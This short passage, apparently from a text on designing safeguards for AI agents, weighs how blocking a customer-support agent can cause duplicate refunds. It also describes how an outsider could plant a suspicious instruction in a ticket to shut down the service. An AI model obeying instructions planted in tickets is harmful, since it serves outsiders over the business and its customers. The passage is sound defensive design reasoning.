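A block can also do damage. If it stops the agent after it has paid a refund but before it has updated the ticket, an employee might pay the customer again. Attackers could also exploit automatic blocks. If any ticket with a suspicious instruction disabled the support agent, an outsider could shut down customer service by writing one. An attacker could disrupt much less if the system held only the tool call that the ticket prompted.
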